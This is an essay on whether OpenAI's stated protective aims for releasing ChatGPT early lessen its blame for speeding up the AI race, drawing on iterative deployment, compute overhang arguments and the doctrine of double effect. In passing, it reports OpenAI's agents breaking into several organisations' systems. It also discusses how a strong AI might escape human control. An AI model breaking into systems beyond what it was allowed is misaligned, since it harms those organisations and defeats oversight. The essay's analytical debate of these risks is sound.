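# Do OpenAI's protective reasons for early release reduce its blame for speeding up the AI race?

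## The ChatGPT launch and the question of blame

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary prose, to the public on 30 November 2022. Within four months Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into its search engine and Google had released a competing chatbot. In February 2023 OpenAI defended early release as a way to protect people, arguing that a gradual transition gives the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt and regulate. Critics answer that the ChatGPT launch set off a commercial race, which left people without the time OpenAI wanted to give them. If the critics are right about the race, would a sincere wish to protect people reduce OpenAI's blame for making AI development faster and less careful?

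### From research preview to race

OpenAI presented the launch modestly. OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "research preview", made it free to use and asked users to report bad answers. The underlying language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words, came from the GPT-3.5 series and had already finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had trained it further for conversation and given it an interface that anyone could use. The company described the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger models so that the developer and society can learn from each before the next. It also admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and sometimes followed harmful instructions.

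Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was just as low-key on launch day, calling the product an early demo and "very much a research release" in a thread that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had nearly decided against releasing it, and co-founder Greg Brockman later told Forbes that nobody at the company had especially liked it. More than a million people used it in the first five days.

Larger companies had comparable technology but had been holding it back. Google had opened a limited version of its conversational model, LaMDA, to consumers in August 2022. Meta had released a chatbot called Blenderbot that same month, to little interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying Blenderbot was boring "because it was made safe". These firms remembered Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot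 that users had goaded into producing racist messages within a day. Google also worried about its liability if a chatbot gave one harmful answer instead of a page of links. In January 2023, Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* explained that OpenAI had moved first because, as a small company, it had less money and reputation at stake.

Google reacted within weeks. In December 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022), relaying a New York Times report, described a "code red" inside the company over the threat to its search engine and said chief executive Sundar Pichai had rearranged dozens of meetings to prioritize a response. Microsoft, an OpenAI investor since 2019, announced a much larger investment on 23 January 2023. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*, put the new deal at $10 billion, on top of about $3 billion already invested.

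On 6 February Pichai (2023), in *An important next step on our AI journey*, introduced Bard, a chatbot that Google would give first to trusted testers and then to the public "in the coming weeks". The next day Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model that Microsoft (2023) described as more powerful than ChatGPT. Altman joined Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on stage. Nadella told the audience that the race in search "starts today" and that Microsoft was going to move fast, according to Goldman (2023), in *The ‘Race Starts Today’ in Search as Microsoft Reveals New OpenAI-Powered Bing*. In an interview that week Nadella said he hoped Google would come out and show it could dance, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Bard made a factual error in its promotional video, and Google's market value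 fell by more than $100 billion.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, just under sixteen weeks after the ChatGPT launch. Its announcement, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), was much like OpenAI's. The two Google executives called Bard an early experiment, warned that it could state falsehoods with confidence, and said the next critical step in improving it was to get feedback from more people. In the same month, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT based on a stronger model, GPT-4.

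The discussion below assumes that the launch contributed to this race, and there is good evidence that it did. The timing fits, Google's alarm was specifically about ChatGPT, and employees at both Google and Meta told reporters in January 2023 that the attention around ChatGPT was creating pressure to move faster. An article excerpted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation in New York, says a little more cautiously that the release "probably pushed others to deployment". The assumption is only that OpenAI made the race start sooner or become more intense. Some race was likely anyway, because Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017, and several of them had already left to found their own chatbot companies.

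### Two kinds of acceleration

People who accuse OpenAI of "accelerating" AI may have either of two effects in mind, and each can hurt people in its own way.

One effect of a faster race is that powerful AI arrives earlier. A popular product attracts investment and talent, competitors bring forward their own releases, and the next generation of models follows sooner than it would have. The worry extends beyond chatbots because OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Earlier arrival is not bad in itself, and is better if AI helps to cure diseases. It does harm when preparation doesn't speed up too. That preparation includes research on keeping such systems under control, new laws, adaptation by schools and employers, and defences against misuse. If, to use invented numbers, society needs ten years to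 prepare and dangerous AI is twelve years away, a race that brings it forward to eight years turns a two-year margin into a two-year shortfall. But if the same events prompt people to finish preparing in six years, the two-year margin is restored. OpenAI can therefore concede that its launch brought powerful AI closer and still maintain that it protected people.

The other effect is that rivals lower their safety standards to keep up. This can do harm even if AGI arrives no sooner, because the systems in use have had less testing and have weaker safeguards. As in other industries, a company that spends three extra months on tests may lose its customers to one that does not, so each may cut its tests short although all would prefer that everybody took the time. OpenAI had already experienced this kind of competition. Axios recounted that its image generator Dall-E 2 came with built-in guardrails,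 and that a smaller competitor called Stable Diffusion then drew attention away from it with a similar service and far fewer limits. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have since built a formal model of firms competing to develop advanced AI. Its main result is the title of a UChicago News article, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The first sign of such pressure at Google was a proposal, reported in January 2023, for a "green lane" that would shorten reviews of potential harm.

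Hurried releases and the early arrival of AGI may harm different people. Hurried releases can hurt people immediately, through false information, faked pictures or biased answers given to very large numbers of users. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, called the competition "a race to the bottom" and wanted people to focus on present harms like these before distant ones. Those who fear the early arrival of AGI mostly worry about later and larger disasters, up to humans losing control of the technology altogether.

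Neither concern has faded. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reported in March that Anthropic, a competitor with a reputation for putting safety first, had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for shared standards so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which the company said put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. The same day, Anthropic announced that it was delaying work on its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "speed limit" on AI development (Landymore, 2026, *Sam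 Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It would be too quick to blame all of this on one product launch, because many companies and governments made decisions in the four years since. OpenAI can answer at most for the part that its own conduct added.

### The vocabulary of blame

An everyday example helps define the moral terms. A woman's neighbour collapses with chest pains. She drives him to the hospital at twice the speed limit and hits and injures a cyclist on the way.

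Whether the drive was permissible is a different question from how culpable she is, meaning how much blame she deserves for it. The two answers usually agree, but not always. If speeding really was the only way to save the man, but she did it because she enjoys frightening other motorists, many people would accept that the drive was permissible and still think badly of her.

She could have three kinds of defence. If her neighbour would have died within minutes, no ambulance was near and the road looked almost empty, she may have a justification, which is a reason why driving fast was not wrong even though it ended in an injury. If the ordinary speed would have been quick enough, and she believed she was keeping to it because her speedometer had failed without warning, driving faster was wrong. But she has an excuse, which is a reason not to blame her for it. If the speedometer worked and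 an ambulance was two minutes away, but she sped off in fear for her neighbour's life when she should have waited, most of us would blame her, though less than somebody racing for fun. Her fear and her concern for him are mitigation, which is a reason to blame her less.

Her wish to save the man can therefore count in her favour in two ways. It can support the claim that she acted rightly, but only if he is really in danger and speed really helps. Even if we decide that she acted wrongly, it can still soften our judgement of her.

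The remaining terms distinguish what she intended, what she foresaw and what she could have foreseen. She intends to reach the hospital, and she intends to speed as her means of getting there. Suppose her route passes a school at closing time and she expects to make some children jump back onto the pavement. She does not want to scare them, but she knows she will, so their fright is foreseen. If she never thinks of the school, but any careful driver in that town would have, their fright is only foreseeable. The cyclist's injury is harder to classify because she did not expect to hit anyone. At most, she foresaw a higher chance of a crash. Most of the dispute over OpenAI concerns risks of this sort, since nobody in November 2022 could be certain how Google would respond or what would result.

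The example needs two changes to resemble the launch. First, motorists behind the woman speed up to keep pace with her and one of them hits the cyclist, because much of the harm that critics attribute to OpenAI comes through other companies. Second, the people at risk are the same people she is trying to save, because critics accuse OpenAI of reducing the time it wanted to give the public.

### What the protective aim might do

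One possible answer is that OpenAI's aim justified the launch, so it did nothing wrong. On this view, society needed experience of real AI systems, early release was a reasonable way to provide it, and the risk of speeding up the race was worth taking. Good intentions alone cannot justify the launch, just as they could not justify speeding to hospital with a passenger who only has a cold. The benefit must also be likely and large enough, and there must be no safer way to achieve it. Philosophers often examine such claims using the doctrine of double effect, under which harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means.

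A more modest answer is that the launch was wrong but its protective aim lessens OpenAI's blame. Two companies could release the same chatbot on the same day with the same knowledge of the risks, one to help people prepare for AI and the other purely for money. Their releases would have the same effect on the race. Anyone who would still blame the first company less believes that good intentions reduce blame.

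One view is that OpenAI's protective aim does not reduce its blame. A company owes care to the people a badly tested product could harm, and it is not obvious why it should owe them less because it meant well. Someone could also reach this view by doubting OpenAI's stated motives and concluding that it wanted users and revenue all along.

On the harshest view, OpenAI's protective reasoning increases its blame, because it shows that the company knew the danger. OpenAI argues publicly that society needs time to adapt, so it can hardly claim that it never considered how a race would affect that time. The woman in the car would be in a similar position if she were an emergency nurse who had spent years treating the victims of speeding drivers.

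These answers can be combined, since a good aim could reduce OpenAI's blame even as knowledge of the danger increases it. The verdict may also differ between the two kinds of acceleration, because the hope of better preparation is directly relevant to AI arriving earlier but much less so to rivals cutting their safety tests. Two other common defences are that some other company would soon have launched a similar chatbot and that rivals chose freely to race. Pichai, quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), has suggested that Google would probably have launched one a few months later. Neither defence depends on OpenAI's intentions, so both would serve a company that cared only about revenue just as well.

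## OpenAI's argument for releasing early

OpenAI made its fullest case for early release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement Sam Altman published in February 2023, almost three months after the ChatGPT launch. The case takes up only a few paragraphs, and most of the statement is about how AGI might help or harm humanity. Altman presented early release as a policy for future models. But OpenAI had already called ChatGPT a step in its iterative deployment, so the same reasons have to justify that launch too.

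### From gradual change to early release

OpenAI's argument starts from the claim that gradual change is safer than sudden change. OpenAI expected powerful AI to speed up progress of every kind and thought people would cope better if they could adjust a little at a time. It particularly wanted to avoid what it called "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If the first AI system that people have to manage is already strong enough to cause a disaster, they may not recover from their first serious mistake. If weaker systems come first, people can make their mistakes with those.

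OpenAI also assumed that people come to understand AI by using it. It wanted them to "personally experience the benefits and downsides", partly because it had little faith in forecasts. Most expert predictions had been wrong so far, it wrote, which made it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. A footnote gave two examples from the company's own history. OpenAI had not expected the scale of models to matter as much as it did, and it had once believed it should release everything it made. The assumption that people learn about AI by using it has some merit. A headteacher who has just marked thirty essays and suspects that a chatbot wrote six probably knows more about language models than one who has read a report on them.

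OpenAI also linked early release to regulation, though it did not quite spell out how. It said a gradual transition gives governments time to put rules in place, and that the best decisions about issues such as bias and job losses would depend on the path the technology took. The implied premise is that lawmakers cannot write good rules for systems that neither they nor their voters have encountered. That seems plausible for chatbots, but it isn't true of every technology. Drug regulators, for example, learn about a new medicine from trials on a limited number of patients before anyone can buy it.

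The last premise is that mistakes do less harm while AI is weak. OpenAI wanted people to work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". A chatbot that invents a court case may embarrass a lawyer, but the same fault in a system running the power grid could black out a city. OpenAI therefore concluded that it should release increasingly powerful models and learn from each one's use in the real world.

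These premises support small steps, but they don't establish how quickly one step should follow another. Suppose that five models, each a little stronger than the last, lead from ChatGPT to AGI. The public would have fifteen years to adapt if a company released one every three years, but only two and a half if it released one every six months, even though the steps would be equally small. And if each release makes rivals hurry, the company may be unable to keep to the slower schedule.

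OpenAI also gave reasons that have little to do with protection. It thought that more use of AI would generally do good, and that wide access would spread power and bring new ideas. Those would be reasons to release a model even if society needed no time to adapt.

### The clause about an unsafe race

OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible downside of deployment, along with helping malicious actors and disrupting society and the economy. It wrote that the balance between upsides and downsides could shift at some point, and that if it did, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment".

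This may be the most important sentence in the statement for judging OpenAI's blame. By February 2023, OpenAI saw a faster race as a downside of releasing models, and one that might help to outweigh the benefits. It evidently thought the benefits were still larger, but it did not explain how it reached that judgement, what it was measuring or how anyone could tell if the balance had shifted. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI catastrophe, had read a draft and told Altman that the sentence was too vague for him to understand fully. In the published version, OpenAI named the plans that might change but did not say what would lead it to change them.

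It is also unclear which kind of acceleration OpenAI meant. The word "unsafe" suggests lower safety standards, but the earlier arrival of powerful AI would threaten the time OpenAI was promising.

Altman's statement pointed to a firmer promise in OpenAI's charter, a published set of principles, to help other organisations with safety instead of racing them in "late-stage AGI development". Under the charter, this promise would typically take effect when a rival project has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Hardly anyone would have described the chatbot market of November 2022 that way, so the promise did not restrict the ChatGPT launch.

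### Why OpenAI preferred AGI soon

In another footnote, Altman went further and argued that an early AGI might be safer than a later one. He distinguished timelines (how long until AGI exists) from takeoff (the passage from the first AGI to far stronger systems). Timelines can be short or long, and takeoff can be slow or fast. Altman wrote that "many of us" at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

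Some invented figures show why this is surprising. Suppose AGI is either five or fifteen years away, and takeoff lasts either five years or six months. The table gives the total time until the far stronger systems arrive in each case.

| | Slow takeoff (5 years) | Fast takeoff (6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines (AGI in 5 years)** | 10 years | 5½ years |
| **Long timelines (AGI in 15 years)** | 20 years | 15½ years |

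Long timelines with a slow takeoff seem best, since they give people ten more years to prepare for AGI than short timelines with a slow takeoff, and just as long to deal with it once it exists. OpenAI's preference for short timelines makes sense only if waiting makes a fast takeoff more likely, so that long timelines with a slow takeoff are hard to get. The choice would then be between ten years, with AGI present for the last five, and fifteen and a half years, with AGI present for only the last six months.

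Choosing the ten years means giving up ten years before AGI to gain four and a half after it. That is a good trade only if a year during takeoff is worth more than about two years before it. It might be, because researchers could test their safety methods on the systems that worry them, governments tend to act on dangers they have already seen, and each model could help people check the next one. But a year during takeoff may also be a year of crisis, when companies and governments are least inclined to stop and think.

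Altman gave two reasons why short timelines might bring a slow takeoff. One was that they seem "more amenable to coordination". In early 2023 only a handful of companies, nearly all of them Western, could build the strongest models, and it is easier to reach an agreement when fewer companies are involved. AGI would probably also take enormous amounts of computing power, so outsiders would know who was working on it. More companies and countries may join the race if AGI takes longer to arrive.

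This is a reason to coordinate early, but it supports an early release only if the release doesn't make coordination harder. The ChatGPT launch probably made it harder, given the race that followed. OpenAI also has much more control over timelines than over takeoff. A company can bring AGI closer by working faster, but the speed of takeoff may depend mostly on the technology. If so, OpenAI accepted a fairly certain harm for an uncertain benefit.

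### The compute overhang

Altman's other reason was that shorter timelines would leave "less of a compute overhang". A compute overhang is computing power that exists but that nobody is yet using for AI.

Suppose that usable computing power starts at one unit and doubles every year, and that AGI requires one unit plus a method that nobody has found. If researchers find the method today, the first AGI uses all the available computing power. Each following year brings a system with twice as much as the last, reaching 32 units after five years. People live with each system for a year before they meet the next.

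Suppose researchers stop work for those five years while chip factories keep running. When somebody finds the method, AGI still needs only one unit, but 32 are available (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). The developer can go from the first AGI to a system with 32 times the computing power as fast as it can connect the chips. A system does not improve in strict proportion to its computing power, but the jump could be very large, and nobody would have had practice with the stages in between.

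In this example, the largest system arrives after five years whether or not anyone finds the method early, but finding it early gives people five years of practice. If AI development worked like this, OpenAI would have an excellent argument for releasing early.

The example assumes, however, that computing power grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. A popular product changes that, because it attracts money for chips and data centres. Microsoft, for example, increased its investment in OpenAI soon after the ChatGPT launch. If such investment makes computing power double every six months, the 32-fold system arrives after two and a half years, and society has lost half its practice time. But OpenAI was seeking more computing power before the launch. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalled that the company had concluded around 2017 that progress depended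 on computing power and had sought far more than it originally planned. So the launch cannot account for all the later spending, but it helped OpenAI and its competitors to pay for it.

A year after Altman's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would raise that much, but pointed out that even one percent of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. Lovely argued that the plan would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he feared, and would make AI more powerful without improving anyone's understanding of it.

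A partial reply is that chips put to work on AI at once are not idle, so they don't add to an overhang in the strict sense, and in 2023 companies wanted many more chips than they could buy. But the overhang argument relied on computing power being scarce when AGI arrived, which would keep takeoff slow. A vast new supply of chips undermines that assumption even if every chip is in use.

### Release, wait, release again

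In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) distinguished releasing models in small steps from releasing them slowly. He argued that a company that really wanted gradual change would wait to release each new model until society had fully adapted to the last one and alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people want, had learned everything they could from it. OpenAI had instead followed ChatGPT with the Bing chatbot within three months and was already planning to announce GPT-4. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it wasn't doing years of research in secret and then releasing everything at once.

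Taken literally, Alexander's rule would be far too strict. Society has arguably not fully adapted to the car, and an AI company that waited for full adaptation might never release a second model. But OpenAI could have followed a weaker rule, such as waiting until outside researchers had finished a round of tests and schools had been through one academic year. That would still have been much slower than what it did.

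Alexander's underlying complaint was that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" by bringing dangerous AI closer. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had moved from around 2043 to 2031. If the new forecast was right, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and a forecast is weak evidence of how much time researchers lost.

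The published argument did not seem to justify full speed, so Alexander, without asking OpenAI, guessed at three arguments that might reflect its real thinking.

In his *race argument*, a careful laboratory is two years ahead of less careful rivals. It can use this lead only once, by slowing down until they catch up. If it slows down now, alignment researchers get two more years to study how to stop chatbots from saying offensive things. If it slows down just before dangerous systems appear, they get two years to study models that might be able to design weapons, which is much more useful. The laboratory should therefore continue at full speed until then.

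The *compute argument* resembles Altman's footnote but starts from methods instead of chips. Alexander imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people might be able to handle and learn from, and one with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not. If researchers have already found the easy improvements in method by the time the weaker AI exists, it can become much stronger only with more computing power, which takes time to buy and is hard to hide. If many easy improvements remain, the AI might find them itself and reach the higher level before anyone notices.

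His *fire alarm argument* is that an AI might sooner or later do something terrible, such as killing several people with a drone, and frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously. It would be much better for that to happen five years before superintelligence arrives than five months before. Faster progress now might be worth the lost time if it lengthens that interval.

Alexander doubted all three. Leads in AI had not lasted. Within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. The alignment researchers he had talked to were already fully occupied with existing models. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also relies on a company that has raced for years suddenly giving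 up its lead for safety, just when that lead is worth the most money.

The race and compute arguments are also hard to use in defense of the ChatGPT launch, because they are reasons to do research quickly, which a company can do without releasing anything. A public release may shorten the company's lead, because rivals learn from it what is possible and what customers want. Only the fire alarm argument depends on the public seeing the technology, and in February 2023 the alarming event was still hypothetical.

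### Does release make change gradual?

Soares told Altman that even if gradual change is better than sudden change, releasing a series of weak systems would do little to make change gradual. He expected some sharp changes whatever OpenAI's release schedule, and thought the most dangerous problems would still have to be solved on the first attempt.

An AI system that is too weak to escape human control cannot show people how a stronger one would behave if it could escape. Similarly, a man might repay ten small loans from a friend, then disappear when the friend lends him his life savings. The small loans were a poor test because they never gave him enough money to make running away worthwhile. People who expect the important dangers to grow smoothly will find this argument too pessimistic, since they expect weaker systems to show milder forms of the same faults. The evidence available in early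 2023 could not settle the disagreement.

Soares also pointed out that there are other ways to learn from a model, such as studying its inner workings. He thought that if companies stopped making AI more capable, safety researchers would need years to catch up with the systems that already existed. He saw iterative deployment as a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of building stronger systems. That charge is about sincerity, and it could be true even if the argument for iterative deployment were sound. He welcomed Altman's promise in the draft to treat the risks as existential, meaning as a threat to humanity's survival, but doubted that the company would keep it.

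Some people outside OpenAI who were themselves afraid of AI took a more favourable view of early release. The reaction to ChatGPT had shown them that the public was much more ready to worry about the technology than they had expected. On this view, early deployment is meant to lengthen the time between the world starting to take AI seriously and humans possibly losing control of it. Some company would eventually have released a comparable product and set off a race, and if that had happened later, more chips and methods might have built up for companies to race with.

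I think this is the best version of OpenAI's case.

This argument explains why the public had to see the technology, and it does not require anyone to stay ahead of competitors. It still depends on how much time public attention added and how much the race took away. Its supporters offered it only as a possibility worth weighing.

### How OpenAI restated its case

Three months after the February statement, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", a premise the statement had mostly left unspoken. They wrote that the possible gains were huge, the cost of building it was falling every year and the number of developers was rising fast. Stopping them all might take a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. If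 somebody is going to build it anyway, a cautious company has a better reason to take part. But the growing number of developers also made coordination harder, and the excitement about ChatGPT had probably increased that number.

The three men proposed an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. Such a limit would provide a way to control the time between steps, which the February argument lacked. They wanted to exempt weaker models from this kind of regulation because they thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies.

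By 2025 OpenAI was presenting the dispute as one about whether progress is sudden or continuous. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it explained that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated its early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI called the ChatGPT release a "Rorschach test" because, it suggested, people who expected a leap saw a setback for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn.

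That is a fair account of the disagreement with Soares, but it leaves out Alexander's objection. Somebody can believe progress is continuous and still think ChatGPT made it too fast. OpenAI had also dropped the race from its list of dangers. In 2023 it named misuse, disruption and an unsafe race as downsides of deployment. In 2025 it sorted the AI failures it foresaw into misuse, disruption and misaligned AI, meaning systems that act against human values or instructions. The two lists had slightly different purposes, so the change need not mean that OpenAI had stopped worrying about a race. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) asked leading laboratories to share ways to "reduce race dynamics".

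By 2025, Altman had grown more confident in the policy. He wrote in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that iterative deployment had been controversial, but he called it "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard. Its popularity with other companies is weak evidence that it protects people, since companies in a race would also want to release early and often.

In *Our principles*, Altman (April 2026) extended the policy to what he called resilience. He argued that society would need its own defences, such as countermeasures against new pathogens and more secure software, because no laboratory could ensure a good future alone. He wrote that people had to understand and absorb each level of AI capability, and "that requires time". This is very close to Alexander's point, but Altman did not say how long OpenAI would wait between levels. He did expect periods in which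 developers would have to solve serious safety problems together before going further. He also acknowledged that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small. He justified the spending by the hope of prosperity for everyone, and did not return to the compute overhang.

The premise that the stakes are low weakens as models become more capable, and by late 2026 OpenAI's leaders were describing very high stakes. In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Altman nevertheless defended iterative deployment at a New York Times conference on 18 November, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems. According to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he called those incidents learning experiences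 and said that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

Twelve days later, OpenAI called for limits that look more like Alexander's sequence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI did not say where that threshold should be, who would check that laboratories respected it, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not.

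## What the doctrine of double effect permits

OpenAI named an unsafe race as a risk of releasing its models, and it kept releasing them. Catholic theologians developed the doctrine of double effect for people in roughly this position, who want to do something good but foresee that it may also do harm. Many secular philosophers now accept some version of the doctrine, and it comes up most often in debates about war and medicine.

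### A man defending his life

Discussions of double effect usually start with Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether a man may kill an attacker to save himself. Aquinas believed that only people with public authority, such as soldiers, may intend to kill, and only for the common good. But he argued that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. If a man fights off a robber to stay alive and the robber dies, the death is "beside the intention", and the man has done nothing unlawful.

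Aquinas added that even a well-meant act becomes unlawful if it is "out of proportion to the end". He meant that a defender may use no more violence than the defence requires, so a man who could stop the robber with a push must not use a sword. *Double Effect and Dual Use* (Briggle, 2005) explains that later writers took the limit more broadly, as a comparison of all the good an act does with all the bad. The two tests can give different answers, because an act can do more good than harm and still do more harm than necessary.

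Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas held the modern doctrine. In a 1937 dissertation, Vicente Alonso argued that Aquinas would have let the defender choose the robber's death as a means of survival, as long as it was not the ultimate goal. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, found this unconvincing. Aquinas let soldiers and officers of the law intend a death for the sake of the common good, so he was evidently using "intend" for means as well as ultimate goals when he denied private defenders the same permission.

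### Mangan's four conditions

For several centuries theologians applied the idea to one kind of case at a time. By Mangan's account, it got its full modern form in a textbook by another Jesuit, Gury, first published in 1850. Mangan's own statement of it, from 1949, is the one philosophers often quote. A person may do something that will have a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold together:

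1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The last of these is the proportionality condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates all four with the standard example of two bomber pilots. The terror bomber attacks a city to kill civilians, hoping their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a weapons factory, knowing that his bombs will also kill people who live nearby. Suppose each raid kills a hundred civilians and shortens the war by a month. Many people would still say that the terror bomber acts wrongly but that the tactical bomber might not.

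The doctrine explains the difference by how each raid is supposed to work. If every civilian had been away in the countryside that night, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, since it needed their deaths. The tactical bomber would have been delighted, because the factory would be just as flattened. Both men want to win the war, and both may hate what they do to the civilians, so neither their ultimate aims nor their feelings separate them. (The test is less clear-cut than it looks, because philosophers disagree about how closely a harm can be tied to a person's means before it counts as part of them.)

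In the other familiar example, a doctor gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve severe pain, expecting it to shorten the patient's life by a few hours. Giving morphine is a normal medical act. The doctor does not want the patient to die sooner, and the morphine would relieve the pain even if it did not shorten the patient's life. Because death is so near and the pain so bad, there is a serious reason to accept the loss of a few hours. A second doctor who gives the same dose to end the pain by killing the patient fails the conditions on intention and means, even though that doctor's final aim is just as kind.

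The example rests on a medical mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists in the care of the dying agree that opioids, given properly, rarely suppress breathing, and research does not support the belief that they hasten death. Doctors who believe opioids hasten death may give too little pain relief for fear of an unlikely side effect. Good intentions and careful moral reasoning did not protect them from this error, and anyone who applies the doctrine to a product launch will have much weaker evidence about its effects.

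### The lethal dose for a kidney stone

The doctrine does not permit every unintended harm, though people often think it does. Suppose a doctor treats a patient's kidney stone with a lethal dose of morphine. She intends only to stop the pain, which is terrible, and his death does not help her stop it, so she satisfies the conditions on the act, the intention and the means. But her intention does not excuse the lethal dose, because the patient would have recovered and a smaller dose would have relieved his pain.

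The difference between her and the doctor at the deathbed is their circumstances. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article lists some of the doctor's: the patient is terminally ill, death is close, the pain is urgent, and the patient or a representative has agreed to the treatment. Consent isn't among Mangan's conditions, and it isn't really a matter of weighing harm against benefit. A patient might refuse a treatment whose benefits clearly outweigh its risks, and a doctor would have to respect that.

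Even if OpenAI proved that it never wanted a race, that would do little to justify its early releases, because the doctrine of double effect also requires a serious enough reason for causing the harm. A doctor may not treat the pain of a kidney stone with a potentially lethal dose of opiates, even if she doesn't intend the patient's death, and a driver may not endanger others by speeding to hospital with a passenger who only has a cold.

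Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who supported the doctrine, thought fellow Catholics had abused it to make themselves comfortable with modern war. She called this "double think about double effect", a phrase Windass took up in the title of *Double Think and Double Effect*. If a commander needs civilians to die in order to win, their deaths are his means, even though he can always describe his purpose as victory and everything else as a side effect.

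Using harm as a means is not always wrong. Hardly anyone objects when a surgeon cuts off a crushed leg to save a patient's life, or when a dentist prods teeth until one hurts to find the bad one. The doctrine is mainly about grave harms that people have a strong right not to suffer, above all the death of innocent people.

### Walzer's addition

Two raids can both be proportionate even if one kills far more people than the other. A crew bombing a factory might kill forty civilians from high altitude but only ten from low altitude, where it could aim better but would be more likely to be shot down. If destroying the factory is important enough to justify forty deaths, it also justifies ten. The proportionality condition would then permit either raid, so the crew could choose the one that was safer for themselves.

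The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that this requires too little of the crew. He thought a person who foresees harm must not only avoid intending it but also try to reduce it, and accept some sacrifice or danger in doing so. Free French pilots did this in the Second World War when they bombed factories in occupied France, flying very low, at greater risk to themselves, to avoid killing French civilians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses Walzer's argument and notes that the rules of war contain similar duties, such as warning civilians before an attack where circumstances permit.

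Walzer's duty of due care did not require soldiers to take risks so great that the mission would almost certainly fail, or that the losses would be too heavy to repeat it. He admitted that nobody can say exactly how much risk is enough, because that depends on the target, the urgency and the equipment. Still, a crew that never considered flying low would plainly have failed in this duty. For a company, the duty would more often mean giving up money, customers or a lead over its competitors than accepting physical danger.

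### A ban or a higher price

In the traditional Catholic version, no benefit can justify using a grave evil as a means. If killing one innocent person were the only way to save a thousand, it would still be forbidden. Gury applied the rule to small evils too, and held that one may never lie, even to save a man's life.

Secular philosophers who accept the doctrine usually hold a milder version, in which harm used as a means needs a stronger justification than the same harm as a side effect. Someone might, for example, accept one death as a side effect of saving five people, but require a hundred lives to be at stake before deliberately killing one person to save them. Warren Quinn, who proposed a revised version of the doctrine, also held that more direct harm requires more benefit to offset it. Some philosophers go further and deny that intentions ever affect whether an act is permissible.

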